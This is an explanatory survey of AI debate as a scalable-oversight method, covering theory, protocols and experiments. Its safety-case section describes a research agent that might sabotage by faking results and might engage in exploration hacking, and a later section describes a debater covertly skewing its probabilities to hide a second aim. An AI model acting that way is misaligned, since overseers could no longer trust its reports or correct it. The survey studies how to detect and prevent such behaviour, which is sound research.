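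Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the digit's strokes, four or six in total. The judge was a small image classifier that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from a few random stroke pixels.

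| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a claim first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column are the best known, but they partly reflect an easier task. Because both debaters had committed to a digit, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar got to use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar could change its claim, the judge still chose among ten digits, as it did without a debate, and the gains were 11.5 and 15.0 points.

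Irving and colleagues used a search program to play both sides instead of training debaters. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and consulted the actual judge. This approximates perfect play. The debaters had information the judge lacked, and they could not misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an honest opponent can counter misleading evidence, but it did not involve long reasoning.

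### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This makes the result weaker than it sounds, because the honest debater may need that power to win. In a debate over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the honest debater would have to know the exact count in each disputed range, while a liar could make up the numbers. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

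*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore sets a stricter standard. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The judge must also be able to do much less work than either debater. The paper considers problems that take T steps to solve, where some steps call for human judgement, such as deciding whether one line of an argument follows from another. The debaters have learned to predict these judgements, but the judge has to ask real people, so the protocol should need as few human answers as possible.

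Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out all T steps of the calculation or argument.
2. Bob names one step that he believes is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's answer is correct, she can write out the true calculation, and Bob will find no wrong step. If it is incorrect, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the calculation himself and comparing. Each honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations, where the logarithm accounts for the extra operations needed to keep track of positions in the text. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. With these debaters, a person checking a 10,000-line proof would have to judge only one line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination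 because the judge reads only selected passages and the rules also allow copies of a debater to be questioned separately.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. In a calculation made up of 1,048,576 simple logical operations, each with two inputs, Bob needs 20 bits to say which operation is wrong. The judge then reads three more bits: Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For any problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it measures only the judge's effort.

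### When people disagree about a step

People do not all give the same answer to a question of judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the answers vary at random. For each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number, which neither controls, to decide which answer the calculation continues with. Bob can stop at any point to dispute a probability. The judge polls people about that step and rules against Alice if her figure is too far off. In their example, Alice is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and claims that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, the judge asks people about that study alone.

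Small errors in many probabilities could still add up. The theorem therefore requires a limit on how sensitive the result is to them: if no probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a yes at the end must change by less than K × δ. K is small for an average over many people's answers, but very large for a calculation of whether the number of yes answers is odd, since changing a single answer reverses that result. The number of human judgements grows with K² but does not depend on T. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is right and at most 2/5 if she is wrong, and repeating the debate widens this gap.

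The judge's workload can be very large even when it does not grow. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers about the disputed step, or roughly 20 million. The theorem is about how the workload scales, and nobody could run the protocol with these constants.

Both versions also cover a model that proposes its own solution and argues for it, provided that people could have checked the full argument given enough time. Debate then saves nearly all of that time, but it does not help with an answer that has no such argument.

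### Testing the assumptions

The 2018 theorem assumes perfect play, and a single mistake during halving can lose Bob the debate. If he points to a half that Alice has described correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If Bob chooses correctly 95% of the time and his mistakes are independent, he has only a 36% chance of making twenty correct choices in a row. At 99%, his chance is 82%. With cross-examination, Bob makes one choice instead of twenty, but he must find the wrong step among a million.

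The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could make errors that its opponent would miss. Having a model debate a copy of itself is meant to ensure this. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on equal ability or on one debater being truthful, and they show that a single prover is sometimes enough. Their main case is a calculation whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, so the judge can check a random sample. Proofs are usually different, because one false line can ruin them. If a 10,000-line proof has one bad line, a random sample of 100 lines has a 1% chance of including it. An opponent who can point to the bad line is therefore especially valuable in mathematics.

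The judge in these proofs has limited time but does not make systematic errors. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether human judges could come close to this standard. They imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge had never studied. Even after the debaters narrowed the dispute to one inference, that inference might contain several terms the judge did not know. The researchers also worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true.

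Even a rare weakness in the judge can cause many wrong verdicts, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of steps but accepts the false rule from the earlier proof about divisibility by 12. A dishonest Alice can use that rule in every proof. Even when Bob finds the error and points to it, the judge rules against him. Polling more people corrects for random variation, but not for a mistake that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions.

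The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, it has enough computing power to do this by redoing every step. In ordinary mathematics, a debater may have good reason to doubt a conclusion but be unable to tell which of a hundred plausible lines is wrong. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol designed to prevent this.

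Even if an honest winning strategy exists, training may not find it. Developers hope that training will reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing its own. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could fail, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to refute lies because there are none left to refute. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Doubly-efficient debate has an advantage here because its honest strategy works against every opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for a wider class of problems and argues that it makes training more stable than a protocol in which the best reply depends on what the opponent does. The guarantee still applies only to the game, and no theorem shows that the usual training methods will learn to play it well.

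### What a developer would have to establish

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what these assumptions would mean for a company that wanted to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each project. The developer would have to defend four claims:

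1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Seeing the agent's scores stop improving is not enough to establish the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid some strategies so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For instance, a critic could hide a kind of objection from people by never using it. One possible test is to freeze the prover and keep training the critic. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover was already playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major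 gap.

To support the second claim, the developer compares debate with an ideal procedure that is impractical to run because it would explore every argument and counterargument and have a judge rule on every branch. The developer must show both that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. Neither is certain. A debater might use a word in different senses in different branches, so that every branch looks valid even though the whole argument is not. The judge's errors also matter, and although researchers can measure them on mathematics, the results may not carry over to other questions.

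The third claim relies on continuing to train the agent through debate while it works. The fourth depends on how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a project, and on average one of them is bad. If sabotage needs ten bad actions, and bad actions are independent, the chance of reaching ten is about one in nine million. But an agent that intended sabotage would concentrate its bad actions in one project. A low average error rate does not rule this out, so the developer also needs evidence that the agent cannot coordinate its errors. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings in which a few errors do little harm, and conclude that even there the argument "is not strong with current techniques."

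### Honest debaters with other aims

Even if all the assumptions hold and the judge reaches the right verdict, the debater may have had a second aim that the verdict does not reveal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody had asked about the cause.

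They prove a version of this for the doubly-efficient protocol with varying human answers. Alice knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. She raises every probability she reports by a small amount Δ if that answer is yes, and lowers every one by Δ if it is no. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because honest debaters also make them when estimating probabilities. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying calculation ends in yes. The information the transcript carries about the unrelated question grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until it reaches a fixed share of the maximum possible.

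Rewarding Alice for winning therefore gives her almost no reason to report exact probabilities rather than slightly shifted ones. If she has any other reason to shift them, she can do so with little effect on her chance of winning. The theorem shows that the rules permit such a debater, but not that training would produce one. The effect is also slow. With K = 1 and Δ at its limit of 1/2,400, Δ² × T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps. The theorem also requires every step's probability to lie between 1% and 99%. In a proof whose steps are clearly right or wrong, Alice has almost no room to shift the probabilities, though she can still choose which of several correct proofs to present.

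Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object when Alice's reports have leaned in one direction over a series of steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long series, but a deliberate shift does not. With a window of 256 steps, this check catches shifts of 1/(16d), the size at which the original protocol stops guaranteeing that a shift won't hurt Alice's chances. An honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, and an Alice who shifts her reports by this much wins at most 1/150 of the time. Catching smaller shifts requires a longer window, and the judge has to collect human answers for every step in it.

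## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and the protocols built against them

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could point to the wrong half of the range because he had done the whole calculation himself. A debater who knows that a conclusion is false but cannot find the flaw in the argument for it has nothing to point to. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had people debate physics questions.

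### The human debates

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project began. Two people who understood a question well stood in for strong models. One defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The researchers avoided questions that needed much mathematical working because they were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and wanted to study less exact reasoning.

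The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. In the first format, debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the debates. Many of these workers rushed, but debates also failed to work reliably with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a case. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with a question of their own.

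The researchers then made the format stricter. Both debaters wrote two to four short claims at the same time and objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow dispute left at the end. Dishonest debaters found ways around these rules too, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the rules that followed.

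| What went wrong | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater changes the meaning of a vague statement later | The opponent may question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement |
| A debater returns to the same question for ever | Choosing where to continue costs a little of the debater's score |
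| A debater exaggerates how certain a claim is | A scoring rule penalises misplaced confidence |
| One of two linked claims is false, but it is unclear which | Probabilities for one claim may depend on the answer to another |

The scoring rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be the case. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator scores 0.02 more than the honest debater on each of the 98 that are true and 5.3 less on each of the two that are false, and so does worse overall. If the judge simply preferred whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the exaggerator would win 98 times in 100.

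### A thousand lemmas, one of them false

None of these rules stopped the dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the flaw, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Checking a few steps at random will probably miss the flaw too.

An argument whose flaw nobody can find is easy to build. A debater can defend a false statement F by choosing a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle, then claiming both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false: the second if A is true, and the first otherwise. Any part X can be split again with a new unsettled statement B, into "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X". Both new parts are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 parts, one of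 them false. A debater who gives every unsettled statement even odds has no reason to suspect one part more than another.

Suppose a prover claims a false theorem that would follow from 1,000 lemmas. One lemma is false, and nobody can tell which. Further debate would let the judge settle any single lemma, so the critic must name one. The critic can only guess, and picks the false lemma once in 1,000 tries. In the other 999, the judge finds the named lemma true and rules for the prover. In training, the prover would earn the full reward for a false theorem 99.9% of the time.

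The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments. A true theorem may also rest on 1,000 lemmas, and a dishonest critic can insist that one of them must be false without saying which. Checking a few lemmas will rarely distinguish a sound proof from one with a single false lemma, because 999 of the flawed proof's 1,000 lemmas are also true. To have a 95% chance of finding the false one, the judge would have to check 950 of them.

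Factoring provides a real example. Let N be the product of two primes, too large for either debater to factor. Standard tests can show that N is not prime without finding a factor. A prover who claims that N is prime can divide the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these statements is false, because only the smaller prime is below √N. If the prover chooses the ranges so that the factor is equally likely to lie in any of them, the critic can only guess. Even after a lucky guess, the critic faces the same problem inside the chosen range, so a critic who could reliably identify the false statement at each step could factor N.

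Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to see through this example. Factoring is known to be much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find the flaw is weak evidence that there is none. The physics arguments gave no such clue. The researchers say they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. However, they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so the finding rests mainly on their own experience.

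Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any of these claims was between near certainty and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of one such claim, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

A critic in mathematics can sometimes refute a claim with a counterexample, without saying which lemma in the proof is wrong. The number 6 refutes the claim about divisibility by 12, however many lemmas a supposed proof contains. Obfuscation is dangerous when the evidence against the conclusion is long, or when the critic cannot put it into words. In the discussion of the post, Barnes considered letting the honest debater argue that the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion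 may come from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may have no argument that a novice could check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. This is far less than the PSPACE theorem had seemed to imply. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the prover write out the whole argument. A prover who claims that N is prime would then have to show a division for every possible factor and could never finish. But an honest prover whose argument is too long to write out would also fail.

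### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the critic only estimates probabilities, so it can express doubt without saying where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the prover Alice and the critic Bob.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The computer draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small bonus if the draw matches her answer.
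2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into parts and relies on an agreed rule for combining them, such as "the claim holds if all its parts hold".
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. The computer draws a true-or-false value for each part from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If Alice bet "too low", she gains the result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she bet "too high", she gains the reverse. Bob loses whatever she gains.
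5. Alice chooses one part, and the debate continues with it from step 2.
6. When a part is simple enough for a person to judge, that person's verdict replaces the draw in step 4.

Step 4 catches Bob if he contradicts himself. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his estimates for its parts imply only 0.2. If Alice bet "too high", she gains 0.7 on average. The stakes grow from round to round, so one late success can make up for an honest Alice's earlier losses.

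In the 1,000-lemma example, Bob can give the theorem a probability of 0 and every lemma a probability of 99.9%. These figures are consistent if he believes exactly one lemma is false and has no idea which. (If he treated the lemmas as independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.) Alice must choose a lemma and bet on it. If she bets that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the lemma is true, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 when it is false. Her average gain is zero, as it is for the opposite bet. Obfuscation therefore earns her nothing, and she has lost the bonus in step 1 because she claimed a false theorem.

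The main theorem guarantees soundness, which protects the judge from a dishonest Alice, and completeness, which protects an honest Alice. Under soundness, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can give probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, so she earns little more than the bonus for the questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs only a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's own. Under completeness, if Alice can answer every part of her argument correctly and the argument meets a condition called stability, she earns at least a fixed reward whatever Bob does.

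The soundness proof describes how to build such a Bob. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice can exploit his estimates, the proof adjusts them, and it shows that a limited number of adjustments is enough. But each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts in a single split, so Alice would have to present the 1,000 lemmas in small groups over several rounds.

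### The stability condition

Stability limits how much small errors in the parts of an argument can affect its conclusion. Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion. The conclusion can therefore be certain to fail only if the supporting studies have, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. For the 1,000-lemma proof, ρ is 1,000, because if exactly one lemma, chosen at random, is false, the proof is certain to fail even though each lemma has only a 0.1% chance of being false.

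The lemma example also shows why the protocol needs the condition. Suppose the theorem is true, all 1,000 lemmas hold, and Bob dishonestly gives the same probabilities as before. Alice knows each lemma is true, so she picks one, bets that 99.9% is too low, and gains 0.001. Bob loses only that amount for denying a true theorem. Alice's average gain was zero when the theorem was false, so it takes on the order of 1,000 debates to tell the two cases apart, about as many as when the critic named a lemma at random.

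Arranging the lemmas in pairs over ten rounds does not help. Each pair has ρ = 2, but the guaranteed reward for a correct answer is (1/ρ)^(rounds + 1), which is (1/2)^11, or 1/2,048. A second proof of the theorem does not help either, because if the theorem is false, each proof may contain just one false lemma, and finding the false lemma in either one is as hard as before.

An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using each part's overall probability instead, as above.

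If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one gains nothing. This improves on the 2020 rules, under which the judge accepted an argument if the critic could not locate its flaw. In training, it is usually safer to withhold a reward from a correct answer than to reward a false one.

One objection is that the protocol excludes the kind of argument that caused the problem. The obfuscated physics arguments succeeded because one hidden error could invalidate a long chain of claims, and the stability condition excludes such chains. It also excludes most mathematical proofs, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says may depend too precisely on every part. The paper suggests that debaters could support mathematical claims with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

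One reply is that an honest prover needs only one stable argument, and training would reward the prover for finding it. If a reviewer doubts a programmer's code, the programmer can add overlapping tests until no single test matters much, but it is less clear what would play this role in a proof. Irving has also stressed in online discussion that stability is only one of the requirements, and that the prover must know the answers to its own subclaims. Without that rule, one could re-encode any problem algebraically so that a single error would leave traces in many places. The argument would then be stable, but the prover might be unable to answer the new questions.

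### A protocol that measures fragility first

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems and is simpler to run. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, and no longer estimates how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates ρ for this split. If it exceeds a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses immediately.
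3. Otherwise, Bob chooses one part at random, favouring the parts on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues with that part.
4. A person judges the last part. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

To calculate ρ, Bob gives each part a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Suppose a claim needs the support of most of 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support it. Overturning the claim takes 17 errors among those 66, so each can have a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice says that only 50 papers support it, one error is enough, so each of the 50 must have a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

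Bob chooses each part with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a part that she has also answered wrongly, even though he does not know which parts those are. Over d rounds, his chance of ending on a false answer is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds of 99 parts each and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64, and 191 repetitions give at least a 95% chance of catching Alice. Checking every part in the final round would take 970,299 judgements.

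Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that honesty is the better strategy on average over many questions. The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, and an honest Bob has the stated chance of exposing a false answer whatever Alice does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. Suppose each of the 1,000 lemmas requires a separate judgement. Any method that is right at least 95% of the time, both when all the lemmas hold and when one is false, needs at least 900 judgements. The bound holds even if an honest critic helps the judge, because the 900 includes the critic's questions.

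For a proof that really has only 1,000 short steps, 900 checks may be feasible, and doubly-efficient debate would need only one check. The factoring example is much harder, because each of its 1,000 ranges contains far too many candidates to try. The bound also assumes that the reasoning behind a judgement can't be examined. A proof checker can examine the reasoning inside a lemma, so mathematics offers a way around the bound that human judgement does not.

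### One prover and no critic

If the critic cannot find the flaw, the judge might do as well without a critic. By a classical theorem, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem if the judge asks random questions. But the judge needs to know the exact rules of the calculation, and nobody can write down the rules of human judgement. Chen and colleagues therefore ask when one prover is enough for a calculation that relies on people's answers.

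A proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out a general method. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer, as in the 1,000-lemma proof. Chen and colleagues give methods for two special cases.

The first is the robust calculation mentioned earlier, which tolerates a small fraction of wrong human answers. The prover lists every question it needed a person to answer, along with the answers. It then proves to the judge that the calculation gives the claimed result with this list, or one very close to it. The judge only has to read a few entries, and puts those questions to real people. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send checksums at the start, which are short summaries of the lists that make it harder to change the answers once the prover knows what the judge will check.

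Suppose a result stays correct even if 1% of the answers are wrong. If the result is wrong but the rest of the calculation is right, more than 1% of the answers must be wrong. A random sample of 299 answers then has a 95% chance of including a wrong one, whether there are 10,000 answers or 10 million. In the version that needs the fewest human answers, their number grows in proportion to one divided by the tolerated fraction of errors, but that version protects the judge only from provers with limited computing power.

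In the other special case, a low-degree polynomial can represent the information source, such as a database. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small share of points, so a false account of the source differs from the true one almost everywhere, and a single random lookup will probably expose it. A standard technique can put any database into this form. Nobody has shown that human judgement has a similar structure, though Chen and colleagues hope eventually to cover sources that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

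Li and colleagues show that every robust calculation of this kind also has a low ρ, so removing the critic does not extend the method to fragile proofs. When a critic can't find the flaw in such a proof, debate has little advantage over having the judge sample a single prover's work.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tries to make the single-prover method efficient enough to use. In cryptography, rewinding means returning a prover to an earlier point in the conversation and asking it something else, which is easy to do with a model. The calculations in the experiments run a classifier on many small random samples of an image's pixels and check whether most of its answers name a given digit. Such a majority vote is usually robust, so the test favours the method and provides little evidence about how it would work on a proof in which every line matters.

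All these methods also assume that people answer individual questions reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies what happens when the person checking makes mistakes. The person asks one model for details, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose the person repeatedly picks one of the 1,000 lemmas at random. If a single lemma is false, reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 2,995 checks. If the person wrongly rejects a true lemma once in every 1,000 checks on average, a true theorem also has only a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 checks.

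### Disagreement about systems beyond human ability

Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to the *Transcript* posted by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky expects that current human institutions, or anything close to them, will be unable to align systems more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Both positions are much broader than the theorems about debate. Those theorems establish which arguments a limited judge can check under stated assumptions, but not how many important decisions rest on such arguments.

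Experiments have not settled how often obfuscation occurs in practice. Irving said online that later studies of scalable oversight, with or without debate, were too underpowered to detect it. A judge's good score on short problems, where a capable critic can usually find the error, is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge will do on long proofs. Irving hopes for more debates with human participants and for question sets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

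## Grade-school problems: the first tests without hidden information

The first experiments on debate and mathematics used problems far too short to hide an obfuscated argument. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In a problem of the same style, Mia has 48 stickers, gives a quarter of them to Ben, and then gives half of what is left to Tom. How many does she keep? Ben gets 12, which leaves 36, so Mia keeps 18. A solver who mistakenly gives Tom half of the original 48 gets 12.

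These tests date from 2024 and 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies used harder problems and stronger models. Elasky and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the debaters and Opus 4.5 as the judge. In 2026, Google DeepMind also trained models through debate. The early tests still matter because they were the first to separate two ways debate might help a judge, by supplying evidence and by helping it reason.

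### Stories the judge could not read

Before turning to mathematics, researchers had mostly tested debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about texts several thousand words long. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debating team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story, then one defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw the question, both answers, the speeches and short quotations that the software had verified. The judge could also question the debaters and decided when to stop.

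With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced them. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended a wrong one, compared with 60% when a person did.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second copy, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. Debates had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words.

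| Debaters and judges on QuALITY | Judge alone, without the story | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, a model judging (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

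Before it heard from the debaters, the model judge did no better than guessing between the two answers, which is right half the time. It did best when Khan and colleagues let the debaters present only quotations, and much better than when it saw both quotations and arguments. It did worst with arguments alone, because the dishonest debater could then lie more easily. Human judges also depended on quotations. In 67% of their wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

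In debates about a story, a dishonest debater could invent a character's motive but not a sentence from the text, because quotations were certified. Word problems have no equivalent safeguard. Both debaters can quote "half of what is left", but the judge has already read those words, and the debaters disagree about what to calculate from them.

Khan and colleagues had tried debate without hidden text before they settled on QuALITY, and it mostly failed. On nine of ten question sets, debate with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge did worse than a well-prompted GPT-4 alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2. One difficulty was that a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question is hard to defend, and debaters assigned one often conceded or pointed out their own mistake. A judge can score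 very well on such debates, but that is weak evidence of how it would do against a debater that argued seriously for the wrong answer.

### Word problems with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge lacked skill rather than information. They took 128 questions from each of nine question sets. In three sets, only the debaters could see the source text, as on QuALITY. In five others, which they call closed tasks, the judge and the debaters saw the same material. These were GSM8K, TruthfulQA, artificial logic puzzles called PrOntoQA, exam questions from many subjects, and very hard science questions. The ninth set combined text with images.

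GSM8K does not include wrong answers, so the researchers had to produce them. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem, which the researchers then ran. A program that produced the known answer became the right option, and one that produced a different number became the wrong option. For Mia's stickers, one program might calculate (48 − 12) / 2 = 18 and the other 48 − 12 − 24 = 12. The wrong options were realistic because they were mistakes a model had made while trying to solve the problem, although some may have been easy to spot.

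Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, each defending one option. They wrote their speeches at the same time, with a limit of 150 words each. They made their case in the first round, attacked the other side's argument in the second and answered the attack in the third. For each speech, the model wrote four drafts and chose the one it rated most persuasive. In consultancy, the same model defended one option while the judge questioned it. The researchers ran every consultancy twice, once with the model defending the right option and once with it defending the wrong one.

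For comparison, each judge also answered alone after seeing the question and the two options. On GSM8K, this baseline falls between the two judge-alone baselines described earlier, in which the judge saw either the bare question or the question with one proposed solution. Here the options are two proposed solutions, written as programs. The judge can compare them line by line, or solve the problem itself and pick the program that gives the same answer.

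Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, including GSM8K. The comparison with the judge alone depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, five closed tasks together |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability to close. Even GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence, because testing four judges gives four chances for a lucky result, and the usual correction would require p below 0.0125.

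These tests also provide little evidence about mathematics in particular, because only 128 of the 640 closed questions came from GSM8K. Debate could have helped on word problems and hurt on the other questions, or the reverse, without changing the pooled result much. Two later experiments, described below, used only GSM8K and so provide more direct evidence about mathematics.

### How debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge

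Suppose a judge working alone picks the right option 75% of the time. A fluent argument for the right option raises this to 90%, and an equally fluent argument for the wrong option lowers it to 50%. In consultancy, the judge hears only one argument, which is for the right option half the time, so its accuracy is (90 + 50) / 2 = 70%. In a debate, it hears both, and if they cancel out, its accuracy returns to 75%. Debate then beats consultancy by five percentage points but does no better than the judge working alone.

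On QuALITY, a judge without the story was close to guessing, so it could gain a lot from what the debaters revealed. A judge of word problems already has the whole problem and some ability to solve it. Debate can improve on that only if it makes the true side more convincing than the false one, which requires a judge that can recognise the better argument.

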